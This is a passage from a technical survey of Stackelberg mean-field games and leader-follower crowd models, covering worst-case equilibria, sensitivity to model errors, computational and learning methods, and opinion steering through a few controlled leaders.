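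A conditional promise can cost even less. Suppose the government promises each user of B a payment of 1.01p, which falls as A loses users. Using B is then better than using A whatever the others do, since 1.01p always exceeds 2p − 1 when p is between 0 and 1. Everyone chooses B, p falls to zero, and the government pays nothing. Like the incentive rules described earlier, this promise relies on payments that nobody collects in equilibrium, but it avoids the problem those rules have with large populations because each resident is promised a separate payment. The government must be able to pay if the plan fails, and residents must believe that it would.

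### A leader who plans for the worst

In *Optimization frameworks and sensitivity analysis of Stackelberg mean-field games*, Guo, Hu and Zhang (2022) develop the pessimistic approach for games played over a fixed number of periods, where the leader acts only once, at the start. Their motivating example is an advertising platform that fixes its auction rules for weeks while advertisers bid continually. The platform cannot dictate which equilibrium advertisers play, and its interests may conflict with theirs.

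The followers may also be less than perfectly rational and settle in any ε-equilibrium. Guo and colleagues relate ε to the economist Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, in which people settle for a choice that is good enough. Writing E_ε(α⁰) for the set of these approximate equilibria under the policy α⁰, and R⁰ for the leader's reward, the value of the game to the leader is

V(ε) = max over α⁰ of [ min over α̃ in E_ε(α⁰) of R⁰(α⁰, α̃) ].

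They write the conditions for an ε-equilibrium as constraints in an optimisation problem, so they can search all the ε-equilibria without assuming that there is only one.

The "following the majority" example shows how much the worst case can change the best policy. Followers choose among several places, each with its own reward. A follower who is alone earns nothing, so once everyone has gathered at one place, nobody gains by leaving. With n places, there are therefore at least n equilibria. Suppose there are two places and the leader sets their rewards, r₁ and r₂. The leader receives r₁ − r₂ if everyone gathers at place 2 and r₂ − r₁ if everyone gathers at place 1, so it profits when the crowd gathers at the place with the smaller reward.

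Suppose the leader sets r₁ = 3 and r₂ = 1. An optimistic leader expects the crowd to gather at place 2, for a profit of 2. But the crowd may just as well gather at place 1, which is better for its members, and the leader would then lose 2. Widening the gap between the rewards raises the possible profit and the possible loss by the same amount. A pessimistic leader sets the two rewards equal, which guarantees a profit of zero. The optimistic plan works only if the whole population coordinates on the place it likes less, and nothing in the model makes that likely.

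### Small errors in the model

A leader who plans for the worst equilibrium can still fail if the model is slightly wrong. Suppose the government in the app example estimates c at 1 and cautiously pays a subsidy of 1.01. If c is really 1.02, a resident who leaves A while everyone else stays gives up 1.02 to receive 1.01, so everyone staying with A is still an equilibrium. The 2% error changes the worst case from everyone using B to nobody using it.

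Guo and colleagues prove that this kind of failure can persist however accurate the model becomes. In their example, prey animals choose between a shelter, worth 1 to each animal, and open ground, worth μ − ε₀. Here μ is the share of the prey in the open, where a crowd can defend itself, and ε₀ is a small penalty, set to 0.1 in the calculations below. A predator that hunts in the open earns 1 − μ. This payoff is not very realistic, since it is highest when no prey are there, but the arithmetic is clear.

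If the prey always make the best choice, they all stay in the shelter. If they tolerate a loss ε a little below 0.1, at most about a tenth of them may be in the open, and the predator is guaranteed a reward of about 0.9. Once ε reaches 0.1, the whole herd may stand in the open, because each animal loses exactly 0.1 compared with the shelter. The predator's guaranteed reward drops from about 0.9 to 0 at that point, so the value of hunting is discontinuous in ε.

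Now let the prey's tolerance be exactly 0.1, and let the predator's model overstate the penalty by a small amount δ. The model predicts that the herd will never gather in the open and that hunting guarantees at least 0.9. The true guarantee is 0, and a smaller δ does not close the gap, because the model's answer approaches 0.9 as δ shrinks.

The error also leads to a worse decision. Guo and colleagues give the predator a lower-effort option that earns a third of the reward from full effort, plus a fixed amount that is 0.3 with these figures. In the model, full effort earns 0.9 and the lower-effort option earns 0.6, so a predator that trusts the model chooses full effort. The true guarantees are 0 for full effort and 0.3 for the lower-effort option, so the predator gives up a guaranteed 0.3 however small the error in its model.

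The example requires the prey's tolerance to equal the penalty exactly. Coincidences like this are less rare than they look, because optimisation tends to produce them. A government that looks for the cheapest effective subsidy will end up just above the level at which the subsidy stops working, where a small error does the most harm.

### Planning for approximate equilibria

Guo and colleagues propose that the leader be more pessimistic than the model requires. If followers tolerate losses of up to ε, the leader should prepare for every behaviour that is an equilibrium with the larger tolerance ε + ε′, where ε′ allows for errors in the model. The predator would then count the herd in the open as a possible outcome and choose the lazier option. In the app example, suppose the government believes its estimate of c is within 0.05 of the truth. To plan for residents who pass up gains of up to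 0.05, it would pay just over 1.05. That subsidy is about 4% larger and, for any true c up to 1.05, prevents the complete failure in which everyone stays with A.

The remedy works because the value of the game is continuous in one direction. It can drop suddenly as ε rises to a critical level, but it does not drop again immediately above that level. Guo and colleagues prove that if ε′ shrinks together with the model's errors, while remaining large enough to cover them, the chosen policy performs as well in the limit as the best policy for the true model. Their condition for "large enough" is

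(C + S)(1 + C + S)^(T+1) δ_p + (T + 1) δ_r ≤ ε′/2.

Here δ_p is the largest error in the probabilities of moving between states, δ_r is the largest error in the rewards, S is the number of states, T is the final period, and C limits how strongly the population distribution affects rewards and probabilities.

Errors in rewards require only a small margin. With T = 10, an error of 0.001 requires an ε′ of 0.022. Errors in the probabilities require a much larger margin because they compound from one period to the next. With three states, as in a simple epidemic model, C = 1 and T = 10, δ_p is multiplied by about 195 million. An error of 0.001 in the probability of infection would then require an ε′ of roughly 390,000. If rewards are at most 1 per period, nobody can earn more than 11 in total, so every possible behaviour would count as an approximate equilibrium and the leader would learn nothing.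 The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a smaller margin may be enough in practice. Still, the guarantee is much more useful in short games where the leader is unsure what people want than in long ones where it is unsure how an infection spreads.

The leader must also choose the margin. The theorem shows that a small enough ε′ avoids needless caution, but not how small it must be.

Li and colleagues also plan for approximate equilibria, in a continuous-time model with a finite number of followers. They observe that a tiny change in the leader's policy can greatly change the set of exact equilibria. A numerically computed policy always differs slightly from the true optimum, so a leader who uses one could face a very different set of responses. Some policies may also have no exact equilibrium. Li and colleagues therefore calculate the leader's worst case when followers tolerate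 losses of up to ε, and then let ε shrink to zero. The result generally differs from the worst case over exact equilibria. It is also easier to compute, because a penalty that grows with the distance from equilibrium can replace the strict equilibrium requirement.

### When people react against the message

A margin for small errors does not help if people respond in the opposite direction from the one the leader expects. In the opinion campaign, each unit of message moved the average opinion by 0.2, and the best message of 2.5 reduced the authority's cost from 1 to 0.5. Suppose instead that residents distrust the authority and take some comfort in disagreeing with it, so that each unit of message moves the average by −0.1. The same message then moves the average to −0.25, and the cost is

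(−0.25 − 1)² + 0.04 × 2.5² = 1.81,

which is much worse than silence.

The campaign can be worthwhile even if the authority has greatly overestimated the response. If each unit of message moves the average by only 0.1, half as much as expected, the cost is 0.81 and the message is still worth sending. It stops being worthwhile when the response falls below about 0.05. An authority that thinks the response could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.2 and wants the best worst-case result should send no message, because a message in either direction could make matters worse.

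To detect this failure, the authority would have to observe how residents respond, for example by trying a weak message first. In this linear model, a message of 0.1 is enough to reveal the direction of the response if the authority can measure the average precisely, and it does little harm if the response is perverse. A larger population or a more exact solution would not have revealed the failure. Choosing between equilibria did not cause it either, since each message has only one equilibrium in both versions of the model.

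### When is there only one equilibrium?

Modellers often avoid the problem of several equilibria by imposing conditions that rule it out. The best known is the monotonicity condition of Lasry and Lions. If f(x, μ) is the cost of being in state x when the population distribution is μ, the condition requires that, for any two distributions μ and μ′,

Σ [f(x, μ) − f(x, μ′)] [μ(x) − μ′(x)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all states. In words, states that gain people become more costly on the whole. People then avoid crowds, and any shift of the population towards a state discourages more people from following. In standard models where the distribution affects costs but not the way states change, this leaves room for only one equilibrium.

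Monotonicity is plausible for congestion. A road becomes slower as more drivers use it, and electricity becomes more expensive when everyone wants it at the same hour. The contacts example is similar, because other people's contacts make one's own more dangerous. Monotonicity also makes policy safer. If c in the app example is −1, so that people dislike sharing an app, there is a single equilibrium, with a share of (1 − a)/2 using A, and the leader needs no theory of how people choose between equilibria. A small error in the model also has a small effect, since a subsidy of 0.2 moves that share from 50% to 40%, or to 40.2% if c is really −1.02.

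Conformity reverses the sign of the sum in the condition. With c = 1, the sum equals −2(p − p′)² for any two shares p and p′, so the condition fails everywhere. It also fails in the opinion campaign whenever residents care about agreeing with each other. This limits the condition's use in social governance, since opinions, habits and norms depend largely on conformity. Even in an epidemic, people who fear a crowded bar may still go because their friends are going.

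A different condition, contraction, can hold even when people conform. It requires that when people expect the mean field to shift, their best responses shift it by less. In the opinion campaign with λ = 1 and κ = 0.25, a rise of 1 in the expected average raises the actual average by only 0.44, because residents also weigh their private leanings and the message. Each message therefore led to one equilibrium even though residents were conformists. Guo and colleagues consider both conditions restrictive, and Laurière notes that contraction is hard to guarantee in many models.

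Whether contraction is plausible depends largely on how much people differ. Suppose residents in the app example also have private tastes, so that some would pay to use A and others to use B, and let the strength of these tastes be spread evenly between −w and w. A rise in the expected share of A users now raises the actual share by c/w times as much. If w is greater than c, private tastes outweigh the pull of the crowd and there is one equilibrium, in which the share using A is

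p = 1/2 − a / (2(w − c)),

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. With c = 1 and w = 2, a subsidy of 0.5 reduces the share from 50% to 25%. If c is really 1.02, the share falls to 24.5%, so the error hardly matters. When everyone had the same tastes, an error of the same size could make the difference between complete success and complete failure.

A unique equilibrium is not enough to make the model's answer reliable. If w is 1.1, the pull of the crowd is almost as strong as private tastes, and a subsidy of only 0.05 reduces the share using A to 25%. If c is really 1.05, the same subsidy reduces the share to zero. A leader therefore needs to know how far the population is from the point where a second equilibrium appears. That is hard to learn from a population that has already settled, because when everyone in a city uses A, the leader can't tell whether they strongly prefer A or are just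 following each other.

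## How are the policies computed or learned?

In the one-shot opinion campaign, a formula gave the average opinion for every message, so the authority could find its best message with a few lines of algebra. Most models have no such formula, so the leader has to try a policy, compute the equilibrium the followers would reach, check how well it serves the leader's aims, and try again. Bensoussan and colleagues describe this as an optimal control problem nested with fixed-point problems.

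Nesting the population's game inside the leader's problem multiplies the computation, because the equilibrium has to be recomputed for each policy the leader tests. For example, a health authority might plan a separate restriction for each week of a year. To see which changes would help, it could vary each week's restriction slightly and recompute the equilibrium. One round of improvement would then require solving 53 population games, one for the original plan and one for each of the 52 changes. In *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation*, Corecco, Thoma and colleagues (2025) use 400 updates of the followers' behaviour to approximate a single equilibrium. At that rate, 1,000 rounds would take about 21 million updates.

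An efficient method that works for every model is unlikely. Corecco and colleagues note that the leader's problem with finitely many players is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Even finding one equilibrium for a fixed policy is thought to be intractable in the worst case, even with only two players. The mean-field approximation stops the difficulty from growing with the population, but the problem of finding the population's equilibrium is still nested inside the leader's problem. In late 2025, Laurière knew of very few numerical methods for Stackelberg mean-field games.

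### Solving both problems at once

Dayanıklı and Laurière (2023), in *A Machine Learning Method for Stackelberg Mean Field Games*, avoid the nesting by letting the computer choose the leader's policy and the followers' behaviour together. A penalty discourages behaviour that is not an equilibrium. In the opinion campaign, this would mean choosing both the message u and the average opinion m to minimise

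(m − 1)² + 0.04u² + ν(m − 0.2u)².

The first two terms are the authority's cost. The last is a penalty with strength ν, which is zero only when m is the average that the message would really produce. A weak penalty makes a policy look better than it is, because m can differ from that average. With ν = 0, the solution is to send no message, with m set as if everyone agreed with the authority anyway. With ν = 1, the message is 1.67 and m is 0.67, although the message would really produce an average of 0.33. With ν = 100, the message is 2.49 and m is 0.50, which is almost exactly the right answer.

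When the game runs over time, no formula like m = 0.2u is available for the penalty. Dayanıklı and Laurière's method instead tracks Y, the cost a follower expects between now and the end. Y must equal the final cost g at the end, so it is normally computed backwards from there, while the population evolves forwards. Their method runs both forwards, using three neural networks. The first gives the leader's policy, the second gives each follower's starting value of Y, and the third gives Z, which measures how much Y changes when a random shock hits the follower. Z also determines the follower's best action.

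A simulation then moves a large number of followers forward in small time steps:

new X = X + b Δt + σ ΔW,

new Y = Y − f Δt + Z ΔW.

The follower's running cost is f. As a follower incurs it, the remaining cost falls by the same amount. If the starting value is too low, Y tends to finish below g. The method adds ν times the average squared gap between Y and g to the leader's cost, then adjusts all three networks to reduce the total, simulating a new population for each adjustment. If the gap is zero for every follower, the followers are in equilibrium.

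Dayanıklı and Laurière prove that the solutions approach those of the original problem as the penalty weight ν grows. They also bound the errors from simulating finitely many followers, using discrete time steps and using networks of limited size. If each follower's state is a single number, halving these bounds takes 16 times as many followers, 4 times as many time steps and 16 times as many neurons, respectively. If the state is three numbers, halving the network bound takes 256 times as many neurons. The constants in the bounds depend on ν, so a penalty strong enough to enforce equilibrium may make these errors worse. The theorems also show only that good networks exist, and training may not find them.

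They tested the method on three versions of a contract problem with a known solution, in which followers put effort into projects and the leader pays them at the end. In one version, the exact effort falls from about 2.2 at the start to 1 at the end. The learned effort followed the exact curve closely in all three versions, and the penalty fell almost to zero, but they report these results only in graphs, without error figures. In another test, a regulator wanted to keep a parameter of bank lending near 0.5 while limiting defaults. The method correctly chose 0.5 when defaults were given no weight, and moved the parameter away from 0.5 to reduce defaults when they were given weight. The second result is plausible, but they did not compare it with an exact solution.

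This method requires full knowledge of the followers' dynamics and costs. It also allows only policies that lead to a single equilibrium. If a policy led to several, minimising over both the policy and the followers' behaviour would favour the equilibrium best for the leader, in effect assuming that the followers will settle on it. Dayanıklı and Laurière leave the choice between equilibria to future work.

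### Other methods for a known model

Corecco and colleagues keep the nested structure but make each round of improvement require much less computation. Their algorithm runs the updates that bring the followers close to equilibrium, then works backwards through them to calculate how a small change in each part of the leader's policy would change the result. In the example of weekly restrictions, one backward pass replaces the 52 extra population games. The algorithm stores only some of the intermediate steps and recomputes the rest, which reduced the memory needed for a 25-round auction from about 17 gigabytes to less than 1. The revenue it predicted for infinitely many bidders was very close to the revenue with about 100. However, the model must be differentiable, and the algorithm does not account for multiple equilibria, so its answer applies to whichever one the updates reach from their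 starting point.

If followers can be in only a few states, neural networks may be unnecessary. *Epidemic Control using Stackelberg Mean Field Game with Budget Constraint* (Liu and Dayanıklı, 2026) models people as susceptible, infected or recovered. It reduces the leader's problem to controlling seven quantities over time: the share of people in each health state, the future cost that a person in each state expects, and the government's remaining budget. This extends the method used for the opinion campaign, where y and ψ measured the value of shifting the average opinion and residents' plans. The algorithm starts from a guess and solves the equations repeatedly until the solution converges. Many other papers assume that the followers have a unique equilibrium. Liu and Dayanıklı prove it, but only for short periods. Their equations are only necessary conditions for an optimal policy, so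 a policy that satisfies them is not guaranteed to be the best.

*Stochastic Mean-Field LQ Stackelberg Differential Games with Random Coefficients* (Yang, Xiong and Wang, 2026) uses neural networks to compute the policies. The program learns the follower's response to many of the leader's trial policies, measures how that response changes with the policy, and then trains the leader. The model's random coefficients rule out the usual Riccati equations. The model has only one follower, so the method has not yet been applied to a population game.

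### Learning by trial and error

A leader who lacks the equations can use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, observes the rewards and makes the successful actions more likely. *Learning in Stackelberg Mean Field Games* (Zeng, Evans and colleagues, 2025) develops an "actor-critic" algorithm of this kind. The actor is a policy, and the critic is an estimate of future rewards that the program uses to judge each action.

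In each iteration, the leader and one representative follower act, and the program records their rewards and the next state. It makes an action more likely if the outcome was better than the critic's estimate, moves the estimated mean field slightly towards the follower's observed state, and corrects the critics. The program changes the leader's policy most slowly, the mean field and the follower's policy faster, and the critics fastest, so the followers have nearly adapted to the leader's policy before it changes much. This lets the program update the leader's policy without pausing to solve the followers' game.

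Zeng and colleagues prove that the algorithm approaches a stationary point, where the slope of the leader's reward with respect to its policy is zero. After k iterations, the smallest expected squared slope so far is at most of order 1/√k, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the bound on the slope itself therefore takes about sixteen times as many iterations. They describe this as the first finite-time guarantee for a Stackelberg mean-field algorithm, meaning one that holds after a finite number of steps.

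The guarantee depends on a condition called "gradient alignment". The leader's policy affects its reward both directly and through the mean field. When the algorithm updates the leader, it treats the estimated mean field as fixed, so it follows only the gradient of the direct effect. Gradient alignment requires the angle between this gradient and the full gradient, which includes both effects, to be less than 90 degrees. It also implies that if one gradient is zero, the other must be too.

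The opinion campaign violates this condition. The direct slope of the authority's cost, with opinions held fixed, is 0.08u, so a weaker message lowers the cost. When the residents' response is included, the slope is 0.16u − 0.4, so a stronger message lowers the cost whenever u is below 2.5. An algorithm that followed the direct slope would end at a message of 0 and a cost of 1, the same result as when the authority and residents move simultaneously. The condition would hold if the second part of the authority's cost were 0.04(u − 5)², because the message that minimises that part, u = 5, would also bring opinion to the target.

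Zeng and colleagues' condition is weaker than the assumptions in earlier work, some of which required the leader's reward to be independent of the followers. But it still excludes a very common situation in government, where the best policy balances the expense of an instrument against the change in behaviour it causes. The condition fails there because the full slope is zero at that balance while the direct slope is not.

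Even when the condition holds, a stationary point may not be the best policy. If the mean field were fixed, every stationary point of the leader's problem would be a global optimum, but this guarantee is lost once the mean field responds. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a small example with several stationary points. The leader is rewarded only if each of two followers goes to the place the other prefers. A payment too small to move them both earns the leader nothing, so a program that tries slightly larger payments may stop because the leader's reward does not improve.

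The guarantee also applies to an altered game, in which Zeng and colleagues reward followers for acting unpredictably. This bonus ensures a unique equilibrium, but it must be large enough for the contraction condition to hold. In the app example with c = 1, a bonus weight of 0.6 would be enough. Without a subsidy, the only equilibrium would then be an even split, and a subsidy of 0.5 would appear to reduce the share using A from 50% to about 10%. Without the bonus, the same subsidy changes nothing if everyone uses A. Real people do behave somewhat unpredictably, but the size of the bonus is chosen to make the proof work, not estimated from data on their behavior.

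Zeng and colleagues compared their algorithm with three others on three simulated problems, running each 30 times. In a market-entry game, it learned faster and earned the leader more. In a game where the leader opens a shop near a popular location, the leader learned faster but the followers learned slightly more slowly. In a game where firms manage inventories, it beat the other Stackelberg mean-field methods, but a multi-agent method called ADAGE earned the leader more. Zeng and colleagues suggest that their algorithm may have done worse than ADAGE because it assumes that inventories follow a normal distribution. The comparisons don't show how close any of the algorithms came to the best policy.

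The algorithm does not need the equations, but it does need a simulator. Each observation shows what would happen if the population had the currently estimated distribution, which is usually wrong during training. A government could not collect these observations from a real population, which has only its actual distribution.

### Learning from fewer simulations

Simulating every follower takes a lot of computation, and many programs discard the results after each update. In *Transition-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Stackelberg Mean-Field Games*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) tried to reuse these results. Their main example is a ride-hailing platform that imposes a service charge on drivers in oversupplied districts. The platform wants to raise the share of ride requests that drivers answer, while each driver wants to earn as much as possible.

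Training has two stages. In the first, the program simulates individual drivers and records where each one was, what the driver did and where the driver went next. It uses these records to train a network that predicts the probability P(k | l, a) that a driver in district l who takes action a will end up in district k. In the second stage, it stops simulating individuals and calculates the distribution directly:

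new share in k = Σ (share in l) × (probability of a in l) × P(k | l, a),

where the sum runs over all districts l and actions a. If 60% of drivers are in one district, 30% of them try to leave for another, and 90% of those attempts succeed, the move involves 16.2% of all drivers. The calculation takes as long for a thousand drivers as for a hundred thousand.

Li, Yu and colleagues took the pattern of ride requests from Manhattan taxi records but simulated the drivers' responses. The table shows the share of requests answered, averaged over five runs.

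| Method | 1,000 drivers | 10,000 drivers | 100,000 drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No service charge | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Individual simulation throughout, stabilised | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Learned transitions | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Learned transitions, stabilised | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The stabilised versions discourage extreme policies and limit the size of the network's parameters. Li, Yu and colleagues added these measures because different random starting policies had led to very different results. With 10,000 drivers, the size closest to Manhattan's fleet of about 13,000 active taxis, learned transitions shortened computing time but did not raise the share of requests answered. They produced a better policy only with much larger fleets.

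The method learns how drivers move, but it assumes that their rewards are known. It also assumes that the crowd does not affect the probabilities of moving, which is questionable in heavy traffic and false in an epidemic. Training took 2,000 episodes, even with the saving in data. If each episode were a day in a real city, training would take about five and a half years, and the platform would be trying out poor policies on real drivers during that time.

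Li, Yu and colleagues obtain a unique equilibrium by assuming, as in the monotonicity condition, that drivers avoid crowded districts. None of these methods therefore protects a leader whose followers might settle in a bad equilibrium. The max-min method of Guo, Hu and Zhang does protect such a leader, but it requires a known model. The tax-learning algorithm of Mi and colleagues trains the government and its simulated citizens in turn. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this leads to an approximate equilibrium but does not search for the worst one.

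A leader with a trustworthy simulator could at least check a policy before using it, by holding it fixed and retraining the followers from many different starting points. Checking a few candidate policies this way takes much less computation than searching for the worst equilibrium at every step of training, though it can miss an equilibrium that none of the starting points leads to. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (Guo and Laurière, 2026) lists computing multiple equilibria among the uses of optimisation methods for ordinary mean-field games.

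## Can a few controlled individuals steer a crowd that follows fixed rules?

Followers in the second family of models drift towards the people they interact with, without looking ahead. A controller steers them by setting the behaviour of a few individuals. Papers on these models usually call these individuals "leaders", although only the controller has a goal.

Fixed rules remove some of the earlier problems. The crowd's path depends only on where it starts, chance and what the controlled individuals do, so the controller does not have to guess which equilibrium people will choose. Followers ignore announcements, so the controller gains nothing by committing to a plan in advance and has no promises to break later. The main difficulty is that a few people have to move a very large crowd.

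### Why ordinary members lose their influence

Suppose N residents hold opinions x₁, …, x_N about a vaccine, and each resident's opinion changes according to

dx_i/dt = (1/N) Σ_j P(x_i, x_j)(x_j − x_i),

where P is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly a person with opinion x_i responds to one with opinion x_j. If influence is mutual, the average opinion m never changes, because any two people pull each other equally far in opposite directions. The residents may come to agree, but only on the average opinion they started with.

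Harms, Herty and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse control in microscopic and mean-field leader-follower models*, study what happens when a controller pushes one of these residents towards a target c. The push is k(m − c), with k negative, so it grows with the distance between the average and the target. It moves the chosen resident directly but moves the average by only 1/N as much, which gives

d(m − c)/dt = (k/N)(m − c).

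With k = −0.1, the gap takes about 350 units of time to halve in a group of 50 people and about 7 million units in a city of a million.

In one simulation, 10,000 individuals started between 2 and 5, and the controller pushed one of them towards a target of 1 for 400 units of time. The crowd did not reach the target, and by the formula its average should cover only about 0.4% of the distance. The outcome was worse when influence weakened with distance. The controlled individual went far past the target, where it had little effect on the others, and from about time 140 the population's average squared distance from the target began to rise.

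Using much stronger control is not realistic. To close the gap at a rate of 0.01, the controller would need k = −100, and with the interaction strength that Harms and colleagues use, the controlled individual would then have to hold an opinion thousands of units away from everyone else's.

Fornasier, Piccoli and Rossi (2018), in *Mean-Field Sparse Optimal Control*, describe the same problem in a more general model and compare it to trying to "steer a river by means of toothpicks". In an infinite population, any fixed number of people makes up a zero share of the whole, so a force that acts only on them doesn't change the crowd's distribution.

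The controller could instead push a fixed share q of the population. The gap then closes at the rate |k|q, however large the population is. But in a city of a million, controlling 10% means controlling 100,000 people rather than a few.

### Leaders whose weight does not shrink

Fornasier, Piccoli and Rossi keep the number of controlled individuals small and give them a different weight. They separate M leaders from N followers and let only N grow. For opinions, Albi and Kalise (2018), in *(Sub)Optimal feedback control of mean field multi-population dynamics*, write the equations as

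dx_i/dt = (1/N) Σ_j P(x_i, x_j)(x_j − x_i) + (1/M) Σ_k S(x_i, y_k)(y_k − x_i),

dy_k/dt = (1/M) Σ_l R(y_k, y_l)(y_l − y_k) + u.

Here x_i is a follower's opinion, y_k is a leader's, and u is the control. S measures how strongly followers respond to leaders, and R measures how strongly leaders respond to one another.

The factor 1/M makes control possible. If P and S are equal, followers respond as strongly to the leaders as a group as to all the followers combined, so a single leader has as much influence as a million followers. With P = S = 1 and every leader at the target, the gap between the followers' average and the target closes at a rate of 1, whatever the size of the crowd.

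The model of Fornasier and colleagues is more general. It gives each individual a position and a velocity, so it can describe pedestrians leaving a room, and it lets leaders respond to followers. Each leader has a separate control u_k, and the controller minimises the total over time of

L + (1/M) Σ_k |u_k|,

where L measures how far the population is from the desired state. The absolute value encourages sparse control, which means leaving most leaders alone most of the time. If the cost were u_k², very small pushes would be almost free and the best plan would spread them widely. With |u_k|, the first unit of push costs as much as any other, so the controller acts only where the benefit is large enough.

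As N grows, the followers become a density μ(x, t), while the leaders remain M separate individuals. In the opinion version, the density satisfies

∂μ/∂t = −∂(Vμ)/∂x, with

V(x) = ∫ P(x, z)(z − x) μ(z) dz + (1/M) Σ_k S(x, y_k)(y_k − x).

V(x) is the speed at which someone with opinion x changes their opinion, and the equation accounts for the people entering and leaving each small range of opinions. V depends on the leaders' positions, so this partial differential equation must be solved together with the leaders' ordinary differential equations. Only the leaders' equations contain the control, so the number of controls to compute does not grow with the size of the crowd.

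Fornasier and colleagues prove that, as N grows, the best controls for N followers converge weakly to a best control for an infinite crowd. This means that the total control applied over any stretch of time approaches its limit, although the control at a given moment may not. For example, a control that switched ever faster between 0 and 2 would converge weakly to a constant control of 1, and a crowd that responds gradually would move almost identically under both. The proof uses Γ-convergence, which does not by itself show how large N must be for the finite and infinite solutions to be close.

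*Mean-field optimal control with stochastic leaders* (Zimper, Djurdjevac and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to leaders subject to random shocks. Because a leader's shocks do not average out, the path of even an infinite crowd stays random, which makes convergence harder to prove. Zimper and colleagues assume that opinions lie in a bounded range and that the controls vary smoothly enough. They show that the best controls for finite crowds have at least one limit as the crowd grows, and that every such limit is a best control for the infinite crowd. They do not show that the controls settle on a single limit.

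Harms and colleagues also tested a single leader with a fixed 10% of the total weight, dividing the other 90% among 9,999 followers. If influence does not depend on distance, the interactions cancel out in the weighted average of all opinions, so only the control changes that average. The gap between the average and the target therefore shrinks at a rate of |k| times the leader's weight. With k = −0.1, the rate is 0.01, a thousand times the rate with one ordinary member, and about 98% of the gap closes in 400 units of time. In the simulation, the leader brought the whole crowd to the target. The test did not include influence that weakens with distance, which had worsened the results when an ordinary member was controlled.

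### Opinion leaders who act through conversations

In the models above, everyone responds to everyone else at once. Kinetic models instead treat opinion change as the result of many two-person conversations, much as Boltzmann's equation describes a gas through collisions between two molecules. *Boltzmann type control of opinion consensus through leaders* (Albi, Pareschi and Zanella, 2018) builds the leaders' control into these conversations, which avoids solving a control problem for the whole population.

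Suppose two leaders with opinions y and z meet. Each moves a fraction γ of the way towards the other, and the control shifts both by the same amount s:

y* = y + γ(z − y) + s,

z* = z + γ(y − z) + s.

The leaders want to be near their target d, but also near the followers' average m, because they need to stay close to people in order to influence them. The number ψ, between 0 and 1, is the weight they give to the target. Albi, Pareschi and Zanella call the pull of the target "radical" and the pull of the followers "populistic". The shift s minimises

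½ψ[(y* − d)² + (z* − d)²] + ½(1 − ψ)[(y* − m)² + (z* − m)²] + νs²/(4γ²),

where ν sets the cost of control. Let A = ψd + (1 − ψ)m, a compromise between the target and the followers' average. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives

(y* − A) + (z* − A) + νs/(2γ²) = 0.

The leaders' moves towards each other cancel in the sum, so y* + z* = y + z + 2s. Substituting this and solving for s gives

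s = β[A − (y + z)/2], with β = 4γ²/(ν + 4γ²).

Whenever two leaders meet, they both shift by a fraction β of the distance between their average opinion and A. With no penalty on control, β is 1 and their average moves all the way to A, while with a very large penalty β is close to 0 and they hardly shift. *Kinetic description of optimal control problems and applications to opinion consensus* (Albi, Herty and Pareschi, 2014) presents an earlier version in which the controller acts on everybody, and every pair shifts by the fraction β of its distance from the target itself.

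Followers have no control term. A follower with opinion x who meets a leader with opinion y moves to x + γ(y − x), and the leader does not change. Averaging over all conversations gives two equations for the leaders' average m_L and the followers' average m:

dm_L/dt = aβ[ψ(d − m_L) + (1 − ψ)(m − m_L)],

dm/dt = bγ(m_L − m),

where a and b depend on how often these meetings take place. If ψ is above 0, both averages converge to the target, however little weight the leaders give it. If ψ is 0, leaders and followers meet somewhere between their starting points and stay there. Without random changes of opinion, everyone ends up exactly at the target, while random changes leave opinions spread around it.

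In the first simulation, opinions ranged from −1 to 1 and leaders made up 5% of the population. Followers started evenly spread between −1 and −0.5, the leaders started around their target of 0.5, and ψ was 0.5. The followers' average opinion was initially −0.75, so A started at −0.125. The leaders therefore first moved away from their target towards the followers, then turned back as the followers came closer.

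Two further simulations had rival groups of leaders with targets of 0.5 and −0.5. When the groups were equally influential and the followers started evenly spread, the followers gathered in the centre. Albi, Pareschi and Zanella compare this with Harold Hotelling's model of two shops on a street, which both move to the middle to attract more customers. In the other, the followers initially leaned towards one group, but the rival group, whose influence on them was set ten times higher, won them over. The three researchers liken this greater influence to better use of the media. The result shows that a large enough advantage in influence can outweigh an unfavourable start, but it does not show that better communication produces such an advantage.

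### When people ignore distant views

In the models so far, followers listen to leaders however much they disagree. In bounded-confidence models, people respond only to opinions within a certain distance of their own, so a leader whose view is further away has no effect on them, whatever weight the model gives that leader.

Suppose all followers hold the opinion 0, listen to a leader only within a distance of 0.5, and move towards that leader at a speed equal to the distance between them. A leader who stays at 1 has no effect on them. A leader who moves to 0.5 attracts the followers and can lead them away by staying 0.5 ahead. The followers never move faster than 0.5, so a leader who keeps moving faster than that eventually loses them. If the followers' opinions differ, the leader has to stay within 0.5 of the follower furthest behind to keep them all.

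Albi, Pareschi and Zanella repeated their first simulation with a listening distance of 0.5 between followers and leaders. The nearest followers started about 1 away from the leaders' average, so at first hardly any of them were listening. The leaders moved towards the crowd and attracted a small group, which then drew the majority towards the target because followers still listened to one another at any distance. If followers had also ignored distant followers, the small group might have left with the leaders and the rest stayed behind.

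The leaders' willingness to approach depends on the value of ψ. They head for A, which has to be at 0 or below to come within 0.5 of the nearest followers at −0.5. With the starting averages, this requires

0.5ψ − 0.75(1 − ψ) ≤ 0,

so ψ can be at most 0.6. Apart from differences among the leaders and random changes of opinion, leaders who cared more about their target than this would stop too far away and persuade nobody.

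The leaders in the simulation approach the followers only because the modellers chose an objective that rewards closeness to them. The control covers only the next conversation, in which approaching brings no progress towards the target. Albi and Kalise instead solve the problem for two leaders and two followers over an unlimited period, with later outcomes counting for less, and then apply the solution to pairs of leaders in a large population. Their objective includes the followers' distance from the target, so a leader has a reason to approach whenever this helps to move followers later.

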